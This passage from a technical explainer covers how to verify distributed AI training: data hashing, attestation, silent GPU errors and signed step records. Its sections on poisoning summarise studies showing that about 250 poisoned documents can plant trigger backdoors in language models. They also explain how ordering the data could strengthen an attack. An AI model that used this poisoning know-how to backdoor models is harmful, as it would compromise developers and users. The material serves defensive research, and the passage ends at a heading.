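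Reproducible builds also don't help if the malicious code is in the source, since every builder will reproduce it. For this reason, PyPI advises projects not to accept binary files from contributors, citing the backdoor in the compression tool xz, which the attacker hid inside a binary archive. Someone still has to read and test the source code that computes gradients.

A software bill of materials, which lists every package and version in an image, helps the operator trace malware that is discovered late. If the operator has stored one for each approved image, they can search for `lightning` 2.6.3 to find which images contained it, then check the attestation records to see which workers ran those images and from what date. The operator can then withdraw the hashes of those images and return to a checkpoint from before that date. The search has to use the right package name. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508*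 (2026), the entry for this incident in a public vulnerability database, lists the affected package as `pytorch-lightning`, whereas Costa found that the attacker had uploaded only `lightning`.

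## Poisoned data and other inputs that unmodified code loads

A training program computes the gradient of whatever examples it reads. Suppose an attacker edits worker 1's shard, the file holding its portion of the training data, so that the example (x = 2, y = 6) becomes (x = 2, y = 1). At θ = 2, the gradient for that example goes from −8 to 12. Worker 1 sends 5 instead of −5, the average of the two workers' gradients goes from −8 to −3, and both workers move θ to 2.15 instead of 2.4. A communication library that flipped the sign of worker 1's gradient would have the same effect. An altered library or loader would change a file hash, but here all the software matches its reference values, and 5 is the correct gradient for the examples in the shard.

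### How little poisoned text is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to compromise a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions.

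The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

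The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The poisoned documents also go into very few gradients. Suppose 1,000 workers train the 13-billion-parameter model on its 260 billion tokens, with 4 million tokens per step. The run takes 65,000 steps, and the workers send 65 million gradients. About 250 of those include a poisoned document, and the workers compute them all correctly.

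Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Ordinary testing might well miss such backdoors, since one poisoned version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within 0.01 of the clean version on seven standard benchmarks.

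The results undermine the assumption that a bigger dataset dilutes the poison, but they are weaker evidence about finished products. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor, and the backdoors from pretraining did not survive the later fine-tuning that the researchers tried. All the models in the study are also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues note that an earlier study found backdoors that persisted through safety training in larger models, although those backdoors were not inserted during pretraining.

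### Poison before and after approval

As with a malicious library, the defence depends on whether the data was poisoned before or after the operator approved it. If an attacker replaces a shard after approval, comparing hashes can reveal the change. If the data was already poisoned, the worker's gradient can meet all six conditions for an intended gradient and still harm the model.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) considers attackers who compromise the site that hosts a dataset, or who alter the dataset in transit or on the user's own storage. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys an expired domain can change what later users download. Insiders are another risk, and the paper cites an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

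Poisoned data can get in before approval because developers collect much of their text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Companies also buy fine-tuning examples from contractors, some of whom could be working for an attacker.

### Signed manifests and hash trees

To detect replaced data, the operator first defines exactly what the dataset contains. The simplest way is a manifest that lists every shard's name, size and hash. The operator signs the manifest with a key that the workers don't hold. A worker checks the signature, hashes each shard and compares the result with the list.

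As with signed drivers, an old manifest's signature remains valid after the operator removes a bad shard from the dataset. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) also consider a malicious host that presents a dataset with a signature made for something else. The worker's measured configuration should therefore contain the hash of the one manifest the run uses.

A hash tree replaces the list with a single value. Take four shards with the measurements 152, 523, 708 and 364, and combine them in pairs with the toy rule used for the boot register:

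- Shards 1 and 2 give 31 × 152 + 523 = 5,235, so 235.
- Shards 3 and 4 give 31 × 708 + 364 = 22,312, so 312.
- Those two results give 31 × 235 + 312 = 7,597, so the root is 597.

The operator publishes 597 in advance as the dataset commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of all four shards. Suppose worker 2 needs only shard 3. It downloads the shard along with two hashes, 364 for shard 4 and 235 for shards 1 and 2 combined. It hashes shard 3 to get 708, combines that with 364 to get 312, and combines 235 with 312 to get 597. This matches the commitment, so worker 2 can use the shard without downloading the other three.

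If an attacker changes shard 3 so that its measurement is 719, the same steps give 653 and then 938. The attacker can also send false values for the two extra hashes, but with a real hash function, nobody knows how to find values that produce the published root.

The number of extra hashes needed to check a shard grows logarithmically with the number of shards. With about a million shards, each check needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For training data that fits on a read-only volume, an operator could also use dm-verity, which uses a Merkle tree too.

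The worker has to hash the same copy of a shard that it trains on, and keep that copy in protected memory until it has finished with the shard. If it hashes the shard after download, leaves it on an ordinary disk and reads it again a week later, the host can change the file in between.

### Accounting for a dataset read in random order

Keeping a large dataset in protected memory is impractical. Training programs usually leave it on disk and fetch single records in random order. Hashing a whole shard every time the program needs one record would be very slow. TPM registers' extend rule is also awkward here, because every reading order would give a different final value.

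Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, solve this with an incremental multiset hash, which gives the same result in whatever order the records arrive. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies does. For a multiset M, the hash is

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

where the product runs over the distinct items b, M_b is the number of times b occurs, and h turns an item into a number. All the multiplication takes place in a finite field of size q. When q is prime, this means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. The prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime.

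For example, let q = 101 and suppose that four records hash to 12, 7, 30 and 5. Multiplying the hashes modulo q in that order gives 84, then 96, then 76. Reading the records in the order 3, 4, 1, 2 gives 49, then 83, then 76 again. If the host alters record 3 so that it hashes to 31, the result is 92. If the loader reads record 2 twice and never reads record 4, the result is 66.

The host could also return the wrong record to the loader. The system therefore hashes each record together with its index, so that item i is d_i || i, where d_i is the record's content. If the loader requests record 3 and the disk returns record 4, the worker hashes the content of record 4 with the index 3. That item isn't in the approved collection, so the final value will be wrong.

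A confidential VM computes a multiset hash of the data as each record arrives from untrusted storage. At the end of the operation, the VM includes the hash in its signed report, and a verifier compares it with the expected value. If the dataset's publisher has released only an ordinary hash, the system can first produce evidence that both hashes came from the same data.

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured this method's overhead on an Intel TDX machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Training GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes, 5.61% of which was overhead. Loading the whole dataset into protected memory and hashing it once made almost no difference to the training time, but it used 2.74 GB of memory instead of 0.04 GB.

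Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so the relative overhead depends on how much other work each record needs. GPT-2 needed 43 milliseconds of computation per record. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model needed 311 milliseconds, and the overhead fell to 1.4%. Preparing the text for training needed only about 4 milliseconds, and the overhead was about 38%, but an operator incurs that only once per dataset. In one test, an elliptic-curve version of the hash cut the hashing overhead by almost half.

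The method has two drawbacks for someone who wants to trust individual gradients. The program must read every record exactly once, so the method doesn't suit a run that stops early or samples only part of the dataset. The check also finishes only after the program has read the whole dataset. If a run reads its dataset once over 30 days and the host replaces a record on day 2, the bad gradient changes θ on day 2, but the hash comes out wrong only on day 30.

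A hash tree over individual records avoids both problems, because the worker can check each record before using it. With a billion records, each lookup would require 30 extra hashes. Computing them takes microseconds, so fetching them from storage would probably account for most of the added time. An operator who prefers the multiset hash could instead commit to each day's records separately. The worker would then detect a mismatch within a day and could return to the previous day's checkpoint.

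Multiset hashes can also be combined across workers. If worker 1 reads records 1 and 2 and worker 2 reads records 3 and 4, their hashes in the toy example are 84 and 49. Multiplying them gives 4,116, which leaves a remainder of 76, the hash of the whole dataset. If both workers processed the same record, or neither did, the product would change. Chantasantitam and colleagues have not built this, and they leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

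### Hashing data as it enters GPU memory

Some training systems load data from storage directly into GPU memory, so CPU software can't hash it as it loads. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the data on the GPU instead.

Sentry adds hashes where the previous method multiplies them. In simplified form, the digest of a dataset is Σ h(M_i) mod q, where M_i is the i-th example. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the program can shuffle the data freely. For each batch:

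1. Sentry loads the examples into GPU memory and hashes each one.
2. It sorts the hashes by data provider, because a shuffled batch may mix examples from several.
3. It adds them to a running total for each provider.
4. The batch continues to the usual preparation steps, such as cropping images, and then to training.

After the last batch, Sentry compares each provider's total with the digest that provider signed. Separate totals narrow down the source of a bad example, but they are available no earlier than the multiset hash.

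The tests used an ordinary workstation GPU and two small datasets, one of 50,000 images and one of about 40,000 text examples. With 32 examples per batch, authentication took 13% of the data-loading time for images and 5% for text. The equivalent checks on a CPU took 41% for images and 76% for text. Increasing the number of providers from one to 128 made authentication only 15% slower.

Gan and Ghodsi define an image's digest as a hash of its pixels. If the hash leaves out the label, an attacker can relabel images without changing the total. The poisoned example at the start of this section changed only the label, y, so the operator should hash the input and the label together.

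Sentry assumes that the user's machine is secure and suggests GPU confidential computing as a way to relax that assumption. But NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks direct transfers from the network into GPU memory, so a confidential worker would probably have to load data through the VM, where CPU software can hash it. Sentry's speed would still help if hashing on the CPU slowed training.

### Checkpoints and settings

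The gradient depends on θ as well as on the batch, and at the start of a run θ often comes from a file. If someone replaces the starting checkpoint so that θ = 4 instead of 2, worker 1 correctly computes a gradient of 5 and worker 2 correctly computes 9. Both loaded the same file, so their copies of θ match and comparing them doesn't reveal the replacement. A language model's starting checkpoint could already contain a backdoor.

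A signed manifest can cover checkpoints too. It should include everything the training program restores, such as the running averages that many optimisers keep and the position in the dataset. Spina and colleagues recommend a signature over the model's parameters, settings and tokenizer, which turns text into numbers. An altered tokenizer would change every batch even if the data shards were unmodified.

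Model files can exceed 100 GB, and Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at boot too slow. They rely instead on authenticated encryption. The worker has to decrypt the file anyway, and decryption fails if anyone has changed it. An older checkpoint encrypted with the same key would also decrypt correctly, so the worker must still check that the file is the intended one. For training, an ordinary hash may be good enough. At 0.8 GB per second, hashing 100 GB takes about two minutes, which is negligible at the start of a month-long run.

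Sentry can also hash and sign a checkpoint while it is still in GPU memory, so nobody can alter it on the way to disk before it is signed. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. For the models Gan and Ghodsi tested, their fastest method was 11 to 269 times faster than the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. Sentry can produce a separate hash for each layer, which helps when fine-tuning is supposed to leave some layers unchanged.

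None of this protects the parameters after the machine has measured them. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that an attacker may then corrupt or replace them.

Hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate η, need the same care. An intruder who changes η on only one worker makes the copies of θ diverge. But if the intruder raises η from 0.05 to 0.5 in the shared configuration file, every worker moves θ from 2 to 6, and the copies still match. At the next step the workers send 15 and 29, the correct gradients for θ = 6, and θ moves to −5.

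The evidence that the PAL\*M system produces for a training run includes hashes of the dataset, the configuration, the model's architecture, the tokenizer and the finished model, along with the GPU's report. The configuration has to list the settings that select the data, such as how often to sample each source. Otherwise someone could double the weight of one website without altering any shard. Settings can also come from the command line or environment variables, which a hash of the configuration file would not cover.

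### The order of the data and the random seed

The order of the examples affects the model even when the examples are correct. Suppose one worker trains on all four examples, one at a time, starting at θ = 2 with η = 0.05. In the order (1, 3), (2, 6), (1, 4), (3, 9), θ ends at 2.96. If (1, 4) comes last, θ ends at 3.05. The other three examples all fit θ = 3 exactly, while (1, 4) fits θ = 4, so it pulls θ upwards and has more influence when it comes last. The multiset hash is the same for both orders.

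Souly and colleagues tested how the position of poisoned examples in fine-tuning data affects an attack. Placing them at the end was very effective if there were at least 100. When they came first, enough clean training afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. However, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but too few at the end, and the researchers could not explain why. In the German experiment, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. An attacker who could choose the order would probably spread the examples over many batches late in the run.

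Chantasantitam and colleagues add an index to each record because reordering can affect model properties such as fairness. The index stops the host from returning record 4 when the loader requests record 3. It doesn't show the order of the requests, because complete reads give the same product in any order. The verifier therefore has to trust both the code that sets the order and the random seed it starts from. The seed is a number that determines the code's apparently random choices, so the same seed and code always give the same shuffle.

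Measuring the shuffling code is not enough if an insider can choose the seed. The insider could try thousands of seeds offline and pick one that puts certain examples last. The remedy is to fix the seed in a way that leaves nobody a choice:

1. The operator publishes the dataset commitment, the hash of the shuffling code, the number of workers and the batch size.
2. Several parties then produce a random number r together, in such a way that none of them can predict or control it.
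3. The seed is H(commitment || r), and the operator records it in the measured configuration.

Publishing the commitment first prevents a data supplier from learning the seed and then arranging records so that the bad ones come late. If the operator alone chose the seed and published its hash before the run, nobody could change the seed afterwards, but the operator could still have tried many seeds beforehand.

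With the seed fixed, a verifier can work out which records each worker should read at every step, so order-dependent hashing becomes useful again. The worker can extend a runtime measurement register with each record as it reads it, and the verifier can compute the one correct final value from the record hashes. If a worker fails and the run restarts with the remaining 999, the records have to be divided differently from then on. The operator also needs a rule for this new division, so that the verifier doesn't mistake an honest restart for an attack.

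### When the approved data is already poisoned

All these methods establish that a worker used the approved data. Spina and colleagues list training-data poisoning in the data pipeline among the threats that "fall outside the scope of infrastructure attestation". If the 250 poisoned documents were in the dataset when the operator computed the root hash, they would pass every worker's check, and every worker would train on them.

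Spot checks are unlikely to find the 250 poisoned documents. If all the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's dataset were about as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset would contain about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

Automatic filters can check all the training data, and attestation can help to show that they ran. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can produce evidence that an approved program turned one dataset into another, with the hashes of both. If the program is a filter, a verifier learns that the training data went through it, but not whether the filter works. A filter that looks for gibberish would probably catch the documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment, but it would miss harmful answers written in fluent English. Their paper also cites an attack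 that teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the training data, so searching for the response would find nothing.

Records of where the data came from address a narrower threat. The Atlas framework requires a signed record for every step that changes a dataset or model, and its threat model includes a service provider who poisons data while preparing it. A verifier could compare the hash of the raw data with the input recorded for the preparation step, and might notice a shard missing from the records. But Spoczynski and colleagues accept that producers may describe their sources falsely, and even an accurate record would not show that a web page was poisoned before the operator collected it.

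A commitment is still useful if someone discovers the poison later, because it shows which shard contained the bad documents and that nobody has altered it since. To find the updates that used those documents, the operator also needs a record linking each batch to its gradient. Without that record, the operator can still use the seed and the shuffling code to work out when the first poisoned document was due, and return to a checkpoint from before that step.

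## Hardware that computes wrongly without reporting an error

A worker with approved software, the right examples and the right θ can still send a wrong gradient if one of its chips makes an arithmetic error. Suppose worker 1's GPU should produce −5. GPUs often store such numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits (for the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven bits for the remaining digits. The exponent bits of −5 are 10000001. If a faulty circuit turns them into 10000011, the number becomes −20. The average of the two workers' gradients then goes from −8 to −15.5, and both workers move θ to 2.775 instead of 2.4. If the fault instead changes the second exponent bit from the left, worker 1's gradient becomes about −9 × 10^19.

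Silent data corruption is a wrong hardware result that raises no error. Attestation does not detect it because the GPU's report covers the chip's identity, firmware and settings, while the fault lies in the circuits that do the arithmetic. A defective GPU still has its genuine key and runs authentic firmware, so it can sign a valid report. An attacker who can disturb a chip's power supply might cause such errors deliberately, and the report would still be valid.

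Ordinary health monitoring doesn't help much either. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found nothing unusual in the status registers, clock speeds or temperatures of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters.

### How often it happens

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the most recent field rate, also from ByteDance, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They ran a detection system on the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as the loss becoming NaN (not a number).

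That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At the same rate, 1,000 workers with eight GPUs each would have about three incidents in a 30-day run. The rate fell as the operators removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. The true rate was probably somewhat higher, because the system checked only a sample of some operations and missed at least one faulty GPU.

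*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two older figures. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its first Gemini models, and Meta counted six interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3. Both figures describe older hardware and are now mainly of historical interest. Meta's count also leaves out errors that didn't stop the run.

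A GPU can develop a fault long after it enters service. Of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked, a quarter appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter in the first two months, and 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. A GPU that passes every test at the start of a run may therefore become defective before the run ends.

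The errors are also intermittent. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had exposed each defective GPU. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times with the same inputs. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large positive number, or infinity. The fault also depended on the inputs, and disappeared when the researchers scaled the numbers outside a certain range.

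### Faulty machines compared with healthy ones

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent errors, and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data. The researchers fixed the order of all the operations and confirmed that the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from faulty hardware. They measured the errors at three levels:

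- Single operations. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the words of a text to each other, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The researchers compared the output of every part and corrected it before the next part used it. Three faulty machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from attention's forward computation were wrong, but on 11 of the 15 the figure was below 0.001%. The wrong values could be very wrong, with average errors of more than 100 times the correct value on some machines.
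- One optimizer step. The researchers let errors build up while the machine computed a full gradient, compared it with the correct one, and then reset the parameters. The size of the error, taken over the whole gradient, was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. On the other 14 machines it never exceeded 3.7%.
- A training period. Here the researchers corrected nothing. The loss on each faulty machine stayed almost identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but the parameters drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted quickly.

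The parameters drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error mainly puts training on a slightly different path, and that the shape of the loss function then drives the two paths apart. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on defective hardware, likewise found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

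Different final parameters don't necessarily mean a worse model. The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. The models fine-tuned on faulty machines were mostly about as accurate as those from healthy ones, and the errors changed no more answers than shuffling the data differently did. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on one task, and the model's accuracy was zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine.

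These experiments used one machine at a time, so the faulty hardware computed everything. If one worker among 1,000 is faulty, a 5.1% error in its gradient would change the average by only about 0.005%, assuming the gradients are of similar size. A malicious worker can multiply its error by 1,000 to offset the averaging. Most hardware faults don't produce errors that large, but those that corrupt the high exponent bits can, which makes them dangerous.

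### Which errors fade and which persist

Because real faults are irregular, other researchers inject artificial ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped single bits in the inputs of a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in the exponent bits noticeably affected the loss. A wrong sign or low digit in a few values made little difference among so many others.

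The effect also depended on whether the fault occurred in a training step's forward pass, which computes the loss, or its backward pass, which computes the gradient from that loss. In both passes, flipping the highest exponent bit produced values that were no longer numbers in almost every operation tested. Other faults in the forward pass seldom affected the final loss, although some caused brief jumps during training. Faults in the backward pass corrupted the gradient directly and sometimes raised its overall size from about 2 to as much as 10^19. The loss then rose over several steps before recovering. In every run, including those with a normal loss, the final parameters differed from those of the fault-free run.

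Clipping the gradient prevented most of the severe damage, but it can also cause the optimizer to discard a whole gradient. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the permitted size divided by the actual size, so if an error makes the actual size overflow to infinity, the gradient is multiplied by zero. In a distributed run, that could waste the work of all 1,000 workers for that step. The optimizer would still move the parameters, using its running average of earlier gradients.

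Altenbernd and colleagues' detector checks for sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates, accounting for jumps in the gradient, and repeats the latest step when it finds one. In the main test, faults occurred about once every 100 steps in the two most sensitive operations. The loss after 10,000 steps was as follows (lower is better).

| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with detection and repeated steps |
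| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Detection slowed training by about 1%. Without it, each fault cost the equivalent of 30 to 40 training steps.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some forward-pass errors do lasting damage. They flipped four bits in each of 100,000 values, in 1% of the training steps of two small language models. These faults were much larger than those Altenbernd and colleagues used. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", the values that attention compares to set how strongly one word influences another, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded. In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered much less.

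Their protection system therefore combines three methods:

1. It computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results.
2. For the rest of the forward pass, it compares how much the values grow within a layer on each worker with the median for the other workers.
3. It multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass and divides the gradient by 2^15 afterwards.

The third method scales the gradients, which changes the effect of a bit flip. A gradient of 2^−15 has the exponent bits 01110000, so flipping the fourth bit from the right to 1 makes the gradient 256 times larger. After scaling, the gradient is 1, with the exponent bits 01111111. Flipping the same bit now changes it to 0 and makes the gradient 256 times smaller, which does far less harm to an average.

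The researchers tested the system by training Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B from random starting parameters. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, unprotected training broke down, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the fault-free loss. The protection slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen. In a separate test with only ten corrupted values per fault, the comparison between workers detected 17 of 48 faults on Llama and 7 of 48 on Qwen.

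Both studies also made recovery easier than it may be in practice, because they switched the faults off while repeating a step. Lei and colleagues found that all the incidents they detected came from lasting defects and recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days apart. Repeating a step on a defective GPU could therefore produce another wrong result, so it is safer to repeat it on a different GPU.

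### Checking a matrix product with a checksum

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and there is a cheap way to check it. Suppose a GPU has to multiply

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is

AB = [19 22; 43 50]

but the GPU returns 54 in place of 50. The check uses the fact that adding up each row of AB gives the same result as multiplying A by the row sums of B:

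1. The row sums of B are 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15.
2. Multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. The rows of the GPU's answer add up to 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 54 = 97.

The second row should add up to 93 but adds up to 97, so it contains an error. By the same method, the columns should add up to 62 and 72, but the GPU's columns add up to 62 and 76. The wrong entry is therefore in the second row and second column, and it is 4 too large.

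The check takes little computation because it doesn't repeat the full matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check takes about 17 million. However, the check covers only the matrix multiplication, so the sums will still match if A was already wrong when the GPU received it.

Rounding makes the check less precise. Suppose the GPU can store only multiples of 5. A healthy GPU would then store the product as [20 20; 45 50], with row sums of 40 and 95 instead of 41 and 93, so it would fail a check that required an exact match. Each entry can be off by up to 2.5, so a row of two entries needs a tolerance of 5. An error that turns 50 into 55 gives a row sum of 100, which is 7 away from 93, so the check detects it. But an error that turns 50 into 45 gives a row sum of 90, which is only 3 away, so the wrong entry passes.

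Training has the same problem on a larger scale, because bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant decimal digits and a row may have thousands of entries. Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect errors with checksums on their faulty machines. Lei and colleagues had more success because they computed the checksums before rounding. A GPU's matrix units add up products in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits only at the end. In tests with artificial faults, the earlier checksums detected errors about 10,000 times smaller than checksums computed after rounding.

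Some errors will still be below the tolerance. One of Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs produced errors smaller than 0.001. Such an error is unlikely to spoil a gradient, though it may slightly change the course of training.

Two runs of the same computation can be compared without a tolerance if the software performs the operations in the same order both times. Many training programs already repeat part of the forward pass to save memory, and Lei and colleagues compare the two results bit by bit. This comparison found 12 of their 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings found the other six. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%. It also caught a bug in the training software that made the program write to the wrong part of memory. Approved code with a valid hash would have contained the same bug.

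Ma and colleagues suggest adding a worker that repeats one other worker's computation at each step and compares the gradients. With 1,000 workers and 10-second steps, it could check each worker once every 2.8 hours. It would eventually catch a GPU that makes frequent errors, but would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching an error that occurs once.

### What attestation could add

A verifier could ask for evidence about the hardware's arithmetic as well as its software. One option is a signed self-test:

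1. The verifier sends a random seed along with the nonce.
2. The worker's measured software generates matrices from the seed, and the GPU multiplies them.
3. The CPU hashes the result and includes the hash in its signed report.
4. The verifier compares the hash with one from a GPU that it trusts.

The new seed prevents the worker from reusing an old answer, and the signature prevents anyone from changing a failure into a pass. But a pass shows only that the GPU handled those inputs correctly at that moment. For the rarest faults that Zheng and colleagues found, even a million replays of the workload that triggers the error would have a 99% chance of producing no error, and a test with different inputs might never trigger the fault.

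Existing tests often miss faults in GPUs that have already passed screening. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults. The diagnostics took hours and detected two of the faulty machines, while the researchers' own system detected all eight over ten training runs per machine. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs.

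Testing a machine at boot, when it already produces its attestation report, may be especially misleading. Lei and colleagues restarted a machine after diagnostics had found a memory fault in one of its GPUs. The GPU then passed every test, but the fault returned a month later. This was a single case, but many training runs last a month, long enough for such a fault to return.

NVIDIA advertises "zero-downtime self-testing" for its Rubin generation, which suggests that the GPU can test itself without leaving service. This would allow tests throughout a run, including after a fault has had time to return. NVIDIA lists the feature separately from confidential computing, and signing the results would be an additional step. An operator who wants to rely on these tests would need to know whether the GPU signs the results and what share of known defective GPUs the tests detect.

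Signed error counters would be easier to add but less informative. GPU memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware repair or report certain errors, and the GPU counts these errors. Signing the count would stop a worker's software from hiding a high count, and a high count could be a good reason to replace the GPU. But a count of zero is little evidence that the GPU computes correctly, because the codes do not check arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the counts and silent errors. Lei and colleagues found a flipped bit in GPU memory that the codes should have caught but did not report.

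Checksum outcomes are the most useful of the three because they concern the training computation itself. Suppose worker 1 sends a signed statement that all its checksums passed at step 500. If the software that calculates them is among the measured files, the other workers learn that the covered multiplications at step 500 were correct to within the tolerance. They learn nothing about operations without a checksum, and little about step 501. The worker must also have the outcome before the all-reduce begins, or a bad gradient could enter the average. Lei and colleagues confirm suspicious results while the GPU is idle, so a worker using their method might have to wait for that confirmation.

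A failed test is better evidence about a GPU's next step than a passed one, because a GPU with one confirmed error will probably make another. Restarting the machine doesn't repair it. Attestation can help because every NVIDIA GPU has a permanent key from the factory. The verifier can keep a list of GPUs with confirmed errors and reject any report signed under one of their certificates. A defective GPU then cannot rejoin the run after a reboot or in a different server, even though its firmware matches every reference value.

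## Evidence that covers the gradient computation itself

An operator can know a worker's software, data and chips and still have no evidence of how the worker arrived at one particular gradient. A step record supplies some. After each step, the worker signs an entry that links its gradient to the code, parameters and batch behind it:

S_t = Sign(t || H(code) || H(θ_t) || H(B_t) || H(g_t) || H(S_{t−1}))

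Here t is the step number, B_t is the worker's batch, g_t is its gradient and S_{t−1} is its previous record. Software in the worker's confidential VM signs each record with the private key tied to the VM's attestation report. In the one-parameter model, worker 1's first record would contain the hashes of θ = 2, of the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), and of the gradient −5. The Atlas records of Spoczynski and colleagues are similar, but each covers a whole pipeline stage, such as a training run, instead of a single step.

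### What a step record exposes

A verifier that collects the records can detect several kinds of substitution:

- A different batch. The verifier can calculate the expected H(B_t) from the seed and the shuffling code.
- An outdated θ. In the basic form of data-parallel training, all the workers' copies should match, so H(θ_t) should be the same in all 1,000 records for a step.
- A different gradient. If worker 1 signs the hash of −5 but sends 5, anyone who receives the 5 can hash it and find the mismatch.
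- A missing or repeated step. If someone removes the record for step 499, the hash inside the record for step 500 no longer matches the record before it.

The verifier should collect the records as the workers produce them, because a compromised worker that stored its own records could rewrite and re-sign old ones.

Ring all-reduce makes a changed gradient harder to find. In the three-worker example, a compromised worker 2 sent 32 instead of −16 for piece p. If its record also contains hashes of the partial sums it received and sent, an auditor can ask for the numbers and find that the −5 it received and its own −11 do not add up to 32. But worker 2 could have recorded its own gradient as 37. The addition would then be correct, and the auditor would have to recompute the gradient from the batch to find the false value.

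A compromised signer can always sign a wrong gradient. Suppose an intruder changes the minus to a plus in the running training program, so that worker 1 computes 25 instead of −5. The signing software hashes the 25, adds the hash of the approved code that it took when the program loaded, and signs the record. The hashes of the code, θ and the batch match their expected values, but the verifier has no expected value for the gradient, so the record commits worker 1 to 25 without showing that 25 is correct.

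An auditor can check a gradient by replaying the training step, but usually can't compare hashes. Different GPU models add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so correctly computed gradients differ slightly and have unrelated hashes. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The auditor therefore needs either the same hardware and software as the worker, or the gradient itself and a tolerance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by measuring how much correctly computed gradients differed across ten GPUs. Replaying randomly chosen parts of a run then added 14.3% to the total computation.

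### What the records cost

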